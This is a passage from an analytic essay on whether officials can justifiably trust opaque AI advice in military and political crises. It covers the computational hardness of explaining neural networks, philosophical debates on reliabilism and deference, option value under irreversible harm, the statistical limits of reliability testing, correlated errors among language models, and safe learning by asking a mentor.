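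Both parties may be right to give up. If they knew how many concepts they shared, each failure would slightly improve the odds of the next attempt, because fewer concepts would remain. But they do not know, so each failure is also evidence that they share less than they hoped. Suppose they begin by thinking every amount of overlap equally likely. The chance of success is then 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/3 on the second if the first fails, 1/4 on the third if both fail, and so on. If an explanation is worth 100 units of effort and each attempt takes 12, the seventh attempt is still worth making, because its expected benefit is 12.5 units, but the eighth is not, because its expected benefit is about 11. They should therefore stop after seven failures, even though they still expect about one in nine of the remaining concepts to be shared. People who begin with a confident estimate of the overlap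 will keep going for longer, because a few failures do little to change it.

In the model, every concept connects directly to every other (a *complete graph*), so the explainer can try any concept next. In real knowledge, most concepts connect to only a few others, and an explainer who has to move between connected concepts may spend a long time in the wrong area. Truong and colleagues therefore regard the complete graph as the best case, but that holds only for an explainer who guesses at random. A good teacher asks questions, and if the listener could say whether a group of concepts contained anything familiar, the teacher could halve the group each time and find a shared concept among 1,000 in about ten questions.

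In another respect, the model makes explanation too easy. It assumes that the explainer can put every concept into words, and KataGo's developer doubts that this can be done for move 37. Even if explanation must sometimes fail, that does not settle whether trust is reasonable in those cases.

### How much work an explanation takes

Complexity theory studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. A method counts as fast if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. For problems in the class NP, a computer can check a proposed solution fast, but finding one may mean searching through a number of possibilities that doubles with each added element. The hardest of these problems are *NP-complete*, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists,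 a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used this theory to compare three kinds of program that take yes-or-no facts and return a yes or a no. The first is a decision tree, which asks a series of questions. The second computes a weighted sum, much as the early checkers programs did to score positions, and compares it with a threshold. The third is a neural network with several layers.

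| Question about an output | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the facts that would reverse it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these facts settle it, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing facts give a yes? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

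For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a "no" answer when given a counterexample. Researchers believe that problems labeled Σ₂ᵖ or #P are harder still.

The first two rows matter most to someone who receives an explanation. If a bank tells a customer that one debt fewer would have reversed its decision, the bank can confirm this by rerunning the network, however hard the change was to find. Now suppose a coastguard system reports that it flagged a freighter because of its registration and last port, and would have done so whatever the other facts were. If the system takes 100 other yes-or-no facts as input, there are more than 10^30 combinations to rule out. One counterexample would refute the report, but no known method can confirm such reports quickly for every network.

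Networks are hard to explain in this sense because they can simulate any logic circuit. A unit that computes 1 − x swaps yes (1) and no (0). A unit that computes x + y − 1, and replaces a negative result with 0, returns 1 only if both inputs are 1. With enough of these units, someone can build a network that encodes a very hard logical puzzle, so that explaining its output amounts to solving the puzzle.

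Worst-case hardness means only that no fast method can explain every network. A network trained to recognise suspicious ships may be much easier to explain than one built to hide a puzzle. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their result, and they do not claim that their measure captures what people mean by understanding. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proved that, for neural networks, considering only realistic inputs does not move the problem into an easier complexity class. This hardness applies to machines as much as to people, so a more capable AI could not explain every network quickly either.

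All this assumes that P ≠ NP, which *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) still described as unsolved on 28 November. Five days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic version of the conjecture. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) calls this version a "warmup" to P ≠ NP.

A stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, is that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted this, and reported that Lean, a program that checks proofs, had verified the result. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. A theoretical result about how fast a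 problem can be solved therefore may not show how hard the problem is in practice.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard it is to explain a neural network by finding a *circuit*, a small set of the network's units that reproduces some behaviour by itself. Finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's behaviour on one input is NP-complete. Requiring the circuit to match the network on every possible input puts the problem in the harder class Σ₂ᵖ. Restricting the search to shallow networks does not remove the difficulty, nor does accepting an approximately smallest circuit.

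A researcher can easily find a circuit that works and contains at least one unit it needs, by removing units one at a time until the behaviour changes. The units left just before the change form the circuit, and the unit whose removal changed the behaviour is the one it needs. The circuit may include many other units that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues think existing methods find roughly this kind of circuit, which would explain why they often produce interesting circuits but rarely minimal ones.

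It may also explain why some circuits match a network on every input researchers try but fail on others. A correct explanation of one output may not show how the system will behave on other inputs, and an enemy has good reason to create situations that nobody tested.

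## When it is reasonable to follow advice nobody can explain

Patients usually cannot explain how a prescribed pill works, but few people would call them unreasonable for taking it on a doctor's advice. Philosophers disagree about whether a doctor or a general may rely on an opaque system in the same way. They also disagree about whether having a good reason to believe advice is enough to justify acting on it.

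### Trusting a process because it works

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight can know that a bus is coming without knowing how eyes work. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations and called the result *computational reliabilism*.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended it to medicine. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Its developers can compare its answers with known solutions and experimental data, and check that the answers do not depend on an arbitrary feature of the model. Doctors can look at the history of successes and failures behind it and ask experts for their judgment. If this evidence is good, the doctors are justified in believing that a dose is right, even though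 nobody can follow the calculation.

The main argument for this position is that explanations do not remove the need for trust. A hospital could add a second program that reports which facts led to the dose, but the doctors would then need a reason to believe that program, which may be as opaque as the first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that transparency only shifts the need for trust elsewhere. Their conclusion does not hold for simple checks, such as the small chess program that confirms a forced checkmate, but nobody has a program like that for chemotherapy doses or campaign plans.

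Doctors also rely on treatments they cannot fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium to steady patients' moods without being sure why it works. Plausible explanations have sometimes misled them. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible because in theory this would keep the cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. *The Allure of Simplicity* describes the reliabilist case as an argument that, for consistency, doctors should judge AI by the same standards of evidence as other treatments.

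Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, replied that aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even an algorithm that stays the same can become wrong when the world changes. They imagine a system that has correctly learned to suspect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, but the system still sends people from that district for surgery they may not need. The mistake is hard to spot, because a patient whose harmless tumour was removed looks the same as one saved by surgery. In war, an enemy may cause such changes deliberately.

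A track record is also hard to apply to an unusual case. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling illness. The model may have scored 95% on a test of diagnosis, but the doctor wants to know how well it does on cases like this one. Which cases are similar depends on the cause of the illness, which is what the doctor is asking the model to identify. Likewise, a government in an unprecedented crisis cannot look up how well a system does in similar crises until it knows which past crises are similar.

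Durán (2025) does not think accuracy is enough either. *Beyond transparency* discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. By Durán's account, it classified about 95% of the photographs correctly, from a collection of some 1,850. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of pictures. Durán still denies that the network's classification could justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. For Durán, reliability also depends on sound scientific practice and on a research community able to accept or reject the results.

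This verdict is surely right, but it weakens the claim that reliability does not require insight. Experts can reject the face classifier because they know something about crime and have no reason to think that the curve of a mouth reveals it. They know much less that would help them tell good military advice from bad when it is surprising, and at least one professional who saw move 37 apparently thought it was a mistake. Computational reliabilism is most convincing where a system answers the same kind of question many times under stable conditions and people soon learn whether it was right. Calculating chemotherapy doses comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but deciding whether to send an ultimatum does not.

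### Are people any less opaque?

Generals cannot say exactly how they reach their decisions either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, reviewed evidence that much human decision-making also has transparency problems. They argued that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how well people can explain their own decisions. People are often mistaken about their own motives and are good at inventing respectable reasons afterwards.

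Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects this argument, which he reduces to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to ask it to be more transparent. Someone who accepts the first premise can still doubt the second. If neither a general nor a machine can explain a plan to invade, a government might reasonably ask both to be more transparent. It might also ask more of the machine than of the general, because engineers can copy a network and rerun it with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a general. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard for certain kinds of situation.

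People also differ from machines in ways that have little to do with self-knowledge. Before Vicksburg, Sherman could ask Grant how the army would eat once it had left its supply lines. Grant could give a useful answer without understanding his own motives, because Sherman could check whether the countryside had enough food. An officer can ask a language model the same question and check the same facts, but cannot assume that the model's next recommendation will be consistent with the reasoning it has just given.

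Another difference is that a general who loses an army may be dismissed, and so has a reason to be careful, whereas nobody can punish a network. Durán and Jongsma answer that users can be responsible for the system, much as doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners they do not fully understand. Holding users responsible ensures that someone is to blame and may make them more careful, but it does not improve the system's advice.

 

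The best reason for a double standard is that good performance on one task is weaker evidence of how a language model will do on the next than of how a person will. People know a good deal about how other people fail. An officer who explains an ambush well can probably recognise one too, because in people these abilities tend to go together. Queloz and Beckmann argue that the same inference is risky for language models, whose answers come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality.

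### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two views of how much weight users should give an AI system that is reliable enough to deserve some. Under *preemption*, which Linda Zagzebski and others defend for human authorities, the authority's verdict should replace the user's own reasons. Under the *total evidence* view, which Lange favours, the verdict is one reason to weigh with the others, though it may be a very strong one.

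The case for preemption rests on track records. Suppose a commander has to judge whether bridges will bear a column of vehicles. The system judges 90 of 100 bridges correctly, and the commander judges 70 correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 63 bridges and both are wrong on 3. They disagree on the other 34, where the system is right on 27 and the commander on 7. A commander who always follows the system is therefore right on 90 bridges, while one who follows it in only half of the disagreements is right on 80.

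The total evidence view does not recommend that compromise. When the system and the commander disagree, the system is right 27 times in 34, or about 79% of the time, so a commander who weighs both opinions will still follow the system. The two views differ here only in how confident the commander should be. Preemption leaves the commander 90% confident that the bridge will hold. But if bridges that the two disagree about are as likely to be sound as not, only about 79% of those the system predicts will hold actually do. The difference might decide whether the whole column crosses at once or one empty truck goes first. Preemption gives the right figure only if the commander's doubts contain no information beyond what the system has already used.

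Suppose a farmer tells the commander that last night's flood shifted one of the bridge's supports. The system, using older pictures, still puts the odds that the bridge is safe at 9 to 1. The commander thinks the farmer's report is 20 times more likely if the bridge is unsafe than if it is safe. That changes the odds to 9 to 20, a 31% chance that the bridge will hold, so the column should stay where it is. Under strict preemption, the commander would set aside the farmer's report and cross.

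Lange's account covers this case explicitly. Users should defer by default, but withhold or revisit deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, if there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account. Opacity makes the last condition hard to apply, because the commander cannot tell whether the system already used the farmer's report. If another unit had entered it, the 9-to-1 odds would already reflect it, and the commander would be counting it twice. If the commander thinks it equally likely that the system did or did not use the report, the chance that the bridge will hold is about 60%. An operator can settle the question without understanding the network by adding the report, running the system again and seeing whether its answer changes.

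A defender of preemption can point out that the factor of 20 is the commander's own guess. With a factor of 3, the bridge would have a 75% chance of holding. Officers who want to overrule a machine can nearly always find some local knowledge to justify it, and allowing this under the total evidence view brings back the errors that preemption was meant to exclude. An army could measure this problem by recording every override and its result. Lange thinks few current systems qualify as authorities at all, because an authority needs sustained accuracy in its field and continuing checks on its reliability.

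### Judgment and handling

The commander had no formula for how much weight to give the farmer. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Nathan Wood and Andrew Rebera argue that such decisions depend on trained judgment and good character. Their default is not to deploy an opaque system. But they treat judgment as a resource that fatigue and stress use up, and describe a commander who can manage the present threat but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. If transparent systems and colleagues cannot reduce the workload enough, this commander may give an opaque system some tasks, such as sorting surveillance data or launching interceptors at incoming missiles.

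Wood and Rebera add that a commander who has delegated should finish the day with almost no capacity for judgment left, since otherwise the delegation was unnecessary. This seems a poor rule for war, where a commander needs to keep some in reserve for surprises. Their test also depends on how tired the commander is, and exhausted people may be bad at noticing that they are exhausted. They do require anyone deploying a system to have some understanding of the mistakes it might make, but in a new kind of crisis that is the knowledge people are most likely to lack.

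Wood and Rebera also argue that people notice things that nobody could put into rules. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target, while a person sees that he is bathing and hesitates. In their view, if engineers could codify this sensitivity, they would probably have built it into the machines. But AlphaGo learned through training to evaluate positions in ways nobody had codified, so a machine may be able to learn an ability even if nobody can put it into rules.

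Wood (2026) proposes in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that soldiers treat opaque systems much as handlers treat combat dogs. Dogs are opaque too and sometimes disobey, but a handler who knows a dog well can sense when it is likely to misbehave. Training also shapes how a dog carries out an order. A hunting retriever told to fetch will bolt for the object, while a guide dog will first make sure its owner is safe. Wood therefore wants a system's handlers to be present while engineers train it, learn what data it uses and what mistakes it makes, and try to trick or break it. The handlers would decide when to use it in the field, answer for the results, and take part in repairs and retraining.

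Wood acknowledges several differences between dogs and machines. One faulty program may control many weapons at once, whereas a frightened dog causes only local harm. An enemy can corrupt a system's data. Soldiers may also become too attached to robots, and one ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover one. Wood concedes in a note that familiarity may lead people to trust an animal without making them much better at predicting its behavior. This concession is serious because relying on opaque systems is dangerous when people trust them more than they can predict them.

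Handling can teach people something about situations that never arise in training, mostly how to recognise them. A handler who knows which situations a system has encountered can see that a city under a new kind of electronic attack is unlike any of them, and keep the system out. Handlers can also invent strange exercises to find out how the system tends to fail when its surroundings change. But they cannot learn what it will do in a crisis nobody thought to anticipate, and Wood agrees that novel environments will always be uncertain.

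Dogs may be easier in this respect, since a dog's body shows fear even in an unfamiliar place. Lange notes that AI systems do not show hesitation or self-doubt in the same way. A handler can also see whether a dog has brought back the right object, and this feedback can train the handler's instincts. An AI system that advises on strategy may give its most important advice only once, and its handler may never find out whether different advice would have been better. The proposal is therefore more promising for a drone that searches buildings than for a system that advises a president.

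### Reasons that officials owe to citizens

Even perfectly reliable advice might be the wrong basis for a public decision. Müller (2020) says in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that Kissinger's worry about machines that cannot explain themselves is also a worry about democratic decision-making. The objection is that officials exercise power on behalf of citizens, who are entitled to examine and dispute the reasons for a decision. If the only reason officials can give is that the machine is usually right, citizens have very little to dispute.

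A good track record is sometimes reason enough to follow advice nobody can explain. If a mayor evacuates a town because a forecasting system with an excellent record predicts a flood, most residents will want to know about the record, not the mathematics, because they already agree that the goal is to keep people safe. A decision to go to war is different because citizens disagree about what is worth fighting for and how many deaths it would justify. Véliz and colleagues raise a similar worry about a system that recommends chemotherapy. Its advice may contain judgments about how much pain a longer life is worth that neither doctor nor patient can find. A track record can show how often the system predicted survival correctly, but not whether it made the right trade between survival and pain.

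Durán and Jongsma accept a version of this point. They describe a system that detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction and want to keep the baby safe. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliable results can justify a belief without justifying an action, and that people still have to deliberate about what to do. This suggests that a government should ask a system what a blockade would probably do, but leave the decision whether to impose one to people who can defend it.

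That division of labour is harder to maintain when a system recommends a whole plan, because the plan combines forecasts with trade-offs. Opaque advice also differs from the secret intelligence on which democracies already fight wars, which its defenders can cite as a precedent, because the reasons for secret decisions can usually be examined later. Historians can now read why President Kennedy's advisers preferred a naval blockade of Cuba to an air strike in 1962, and argue about whether they were right. If those advisers had followed an opaque system, the archive would contain its recommendation and perhaps its test scores, but not the reasons for the recommendation.

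## Why a good track record is not enough when errors are irreversible

Suppose officials have chosen their own goal and need an AI system only to find a plan that will achieve it. Nobody can follow the system's reasoning, but its plans have been sound 99.5% of the time. Whether that record is a good enough reason to trust the next plan depends on how much harm a bad one would do and whether anyone could catch it in time.

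### What a second look is worth

Say that a sound plan gains 10 and a bad one loses 1,000, in whatever units the officials use to compare outcomes, and that nobody can undo the plan once it begins. Acting at once is worth, on average,

0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95.

Alternatively, the officials could spend a week inspecting the plan, at a cost of 2. If inspection would reveal a bad plan, they would carry out only sound ones, and waiting would be worth

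0.995 × 10 − 2 = 7.95.

But if nobody can assess the plan, the officials will know no more in a week than they know today. The delay still subtracts 2, so waiting is worth only 4.95 − 2 = 2.95, and they would do better to act at once.

The delay is worthwhile because the loss is large and irreversible. If the officials could call off a bad plan after losing only 20, acting at once would be worth 9.85, and an inspection would waste 2.

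An inspection can be useful without being perfect. If it never rejects a sound plan, waiting for it is as good as acting at once when it catches 40% of bad plans, and better when it catches more. Officers who cannot follow a blockade plan as a whole might catch 40% of bad plans just by checking the fuel and timetable, if bad plans often fail because of details like these.

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for natural environments. People who leave an ancient forest standing this year can still clear it for a mine next year, but they cannot restore it once they have cleared it. Arrow and Fisher concluded that people should convert such places more slowly when they are uncertain how much they will value them later. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year and called the result the *irreversibility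 effect*.

Both analyses assume that people will learn something while they wait. If a plan is opaque, they may learn nothing about it, however long they study it. They may still learn about the world, for instance that the adversary has backed down, and the chance of such news could be reason enough to wait. The figure of 2.95 applies when such news is unlikely.

In the example, acting on an opaque plan still has a positive value, so a defender of such systems could accept the argument so far and act anyway, but that value depends heavily on the assumed loss and reliability. If a bad plan loses 2,000 instead of 1,000, acting at once is worth −0.05, and nobody can estimate the losses from a war to within a factor of two. If the loss stays at 1,000 but the system is right 98.5% of the time instead of 99.5%, acting is worth −5.15. The officials therefore need to know the system's reliability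 very accurately.

### How many successes are enough

Acting breaks even when the system fails once in 101 cases, because 100 gains of 10 then cancel one loss of 1,000. The system must therefore be right at least 99.01% of the time, which the officials can try to establish by testing it.

If a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases and the trials are independent, it has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of passing *n* trials in a row. A system that fails once in 101 cases has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing 302 trials in a row. If a system passes them all, the officials can be 95% confident, in the usual statistical sense, that it fails less than once in 101 cases.

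After *n* trials without a failure, the officials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*, and it works because (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small, which is about 5% when *pn* = 3. The officials need about 300 failure-free trials to show that the system breaks even, and about 600 to support the 99.5% assumed in the example. A single failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so they would then need about 480 trials to show that the system breaks even.

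An army could test a supply-truck routing system 300 times within weeks. But the number of trials needed grows with the size of the possible loss. If a bad plan loses 1,000,000, the acceptable failure rate is only about one in 100,000 cases, and showing that the system meets it takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

One could object that 95% confidence is an arbitrary standard and that favourable odds are enough. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses a formula that fits this approach. Someone who knows nothing about a success rate and then sees *n* successes in *n* trials should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 99 successes this is 100/101, exactly the break-even point. For the larger loss, the same reasoning requires about 100,000 successes. Requiring only favourable odds takes a third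 as many trials as requiring 95% confidence, but that is still too many if only a few dozen are available.

### Why nobody can test for very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A computer that just met this limit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or over 1.1 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

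Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which each repair made a program less likely to fail. They projected that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The frequent faults appear first, so the remaining ones are the hardest to find by testing.

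Littlewood and Strigini explain that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and people know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing is only 50%. To be equally confident of a billion hours, they would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that statistical tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

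Very reliable systems can still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention the telephone switches in the Bell network, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew how reliable the switches were from running many copies for a long time.

Engineers can sometimes trust a new design sooner because they understand it. They know how steel behaves under load, so they can build a bridge stronger than it needs to be and expect it to hold under ordinary traffic. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such margin, because it fails on particular combinations of events instead of giving way gradually under stress. But they accept that strong prior beliefs can make up for missing trials if those beliefs have a scientific basis. Such beliefs are hardest to justify for an opaque system, because people have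 little besides its results to base them on.

### Crises as test cases

A system that advises on war is in one way easier to test than a flight computer, because people consult it less often. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach their one-in-a-billion standard in about 16 days. But they also warned that testers have to determine whether each answer is right. Nobody has hundreds of nuclear crisis cases with known answers to test the system's advice against.

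Even by a generous count, only a few dozen crises since 1945 might have led to nuclear war. If there were 50, and a system would have given the right advice in all of them, its failure rate could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three. That is six times the break-even rate when a bad plan loses 1,000, and 6,000 times the rate when it loses 1,000,000. False alarms, such as the one the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983, add some cases, but not the hundreds of thousands needed to show that the failure rate is below the second break-even rate.

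Historians also cannot judge whether every answer is right. They know that the blockade of Cuba in 1962 did not lead to nuclear war, but not what would have happened after an air strike, so they cannot be confident that a system recommending the air strike is wrong. A language model that recommends the blockade may just be repeating the histories in its training data.

The 50 crises count as 50 trials only if they resemble the next crisis. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether experience of building automatic landing systems was evidence about building computerised flight controls, and found that nobody had a measure of similarity that could answer the question. Those two tasks are far more alike than the Cuban missile crisis and a crisis that begins with a cyberattack on early-warning satellites.

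An army could run 300,000 simulated crises instead, but those trials would not measure the system's reliability in a real war. Even if the system goes wrong in only one situation in a million, an enemy who finds that situation and can recreate it can make the system fail every time.

### Agreement among several AIs

Several AI systems together might justify enough trust even if one cannot. Hill and Blair propose cross-checks between AIs, modelled on field artillery, where a crew fires only if separately calculated firing data match. A plan would pass if the AIs agreed on it, and people would intervene if the AIs disagreed.

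Agreement among several systems is much less reassuring if a shared cause can mislead them all. Suppose a commander has two plans, one sound and one disastrous, and three systems each pick the wrong one 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125% of cases. If each is still wrong 5% of the time, but a shared cause such as a forged report misleads all three in 2% of cases, they are all wrong in about 2% of cases, or about 160 times as often.

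With the payoffs used earlier, whether unanimous advice is worth taking depends on this difference. Acting on it is worth about 9.85 if the errors are independent and about −12 if they have the shared cause, even though each system is equally accurate and the commander sees the same verdict in both cases.

#### How independent are language models?

Researchers measure how far errors coincide with a correlation, which is 0 if they are independent and, for equally accurate systems, 1 if they always occur together. For two systems with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and correlation *ρ*, both are wrong in a fraction

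*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

of cases, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out. The shared cause in the example gives each pair of systems a correlation of about 0.39.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that the votes of nine language models from seven companies were worth only about two independent votes. The models judged how one sentence related to another in 1,000 pairs, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that *k* correlated votes are worth, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is their correlation, gives 2.18 for the nine models. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer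 than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

The questions were hard, people often disagree on them, and each model was wrong about a third of the time, so the correlation might be different for systems that are wrong 5% of the time. But the same pattern appears elsewhere. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when small models make rough numerical estimates, 30 estimates from different models are about as informative as 1.65 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

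Buying systems from different companies protects against errors less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

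Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 models, using simple classifiers to judge claims true or false from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families rather than the same one cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Two systems can often be wrong together just because each is often wrong, so a more accurate checker may be better than a less similar one.

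#### Why testing them in pairs is not enough

Suppose an army tests three systems on 100 cases. Each system makes ten errors, and each pair fails together on exactly one case, the number expected if their errors were independent. If that case is the same for every pair, all three systems fail together on 1% of cases. If it is different for each pair, the three never all fail together. The pairwise results are the same either way, but a commander who relies on unanimity is in much more danger in the first situation.

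*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations between systems' errors cannot determine how often all the systems fail at once. Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise results predicted 2.3%. The answer key may be wrong for some of those 17. A commander who consulted the models would have no answer key to check their answers against.

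Seeing no joint failures in testing is also weak evidence that versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and that fail together once in 10 million hours. After a century of tests, engineers would probably have seen no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would conclude that the combined system was hundreds of times safer than it was.

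#### Where agreement does help

The most favourable evidence comes from problems with many possible answers, where wrong answers tend to scatter, so models rarely agree unless they are right. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four independently trained models each solve a problem once and took their most common answer. On 500 mathematics problems, all four gave the same wrong answer only 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 3% on graduate science questions and 14% on a general test with up to ten options per question, where wrong answers are more likely to coincide.

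Artillery calculations are closer to the mathematics problems. Two crews who make separate mistakes will rarely get the same wrong bearing, although they will if both start from the same wrong map reference. A question such as whether to strike has only two answers, so any two systems that get it wrong will agree. Agreement on a detailed plan would be stronger evidence that the systems are right, provided they did not all learn it from the same books.

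In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 programmers to write separate versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They then ran a million random inputs through the 48 versions that had passed an initial test. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent.

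Voting still reduced failures a great deal, from an average of 387 inputs for single versions to 131 for groups of three. About two-thirds of all possible groups of three had no failures in the million cases. Some of those groups were bound to do well by luck, so an army that picked one because of this result would need fresh tests before applying the rule of three. Hill and Blair's proposal is therefore likely to reduce errors, but nobody can calculate the remaining risk by multiplying error rates.

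Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. A commander's goal is usually much more ambiguous than a specification for a radar program. "Force the enemy to withdraw without widening the war" leaves open what counts as withdrawing or widening, and several systems may fill these gaps in the same way. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, also worry that armies using similar models will lose the variety of viewpoints that helps people recognise deception and surprise.

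Hill and Blair's second gate, which sends disagreements to people, is better justified than the first. If two systems give incompatible answers to the same factual question, at least one is wrong, however correlated their errors are. Gorbett and colleagues extend this to systems that agree. They ask each model about two opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and people can detect it without knowing the right answer. An army could test its advisers this way on questions about a real crisis. Passing the check is only weak evidence that the models are right, because it misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

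### Learning when one mistake is final

Most theory about learning machines assumes that a machine can always try again after a mistake, as a Go player can start another game after losing. The theory allows any number of mistakes as long as the average loss per decision falls towards zero. Even a catastrophic, irreversible mistake can meet this standard if the theory assigns it a finite loss and the machine keeps making decisions afterwards.

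Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied machines for which a single mistake can be irreversible. In their model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the machine tries to maximise the product of these chances over all its decisions. A machine that takes 100 actions, each 99% safe, has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

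An AI system cannot learn by experiment alone when its errors can be irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the system cannot work out which is which from what it has observed so far.

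Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore let the machine ask a mentor what to do. They show that, in the worst case, a machine that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided it with certainty. Their second result further assumes that the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn by standard methods, and that an action the mentor would take in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case. Under these assumptions, the machine can ask less and less often while its total extra risk compared with the mentor's falls towards zero as the number of decisions grows. The 2025 paper extends this result to machines that must also earn high rewards in a world where some changes are permanent.

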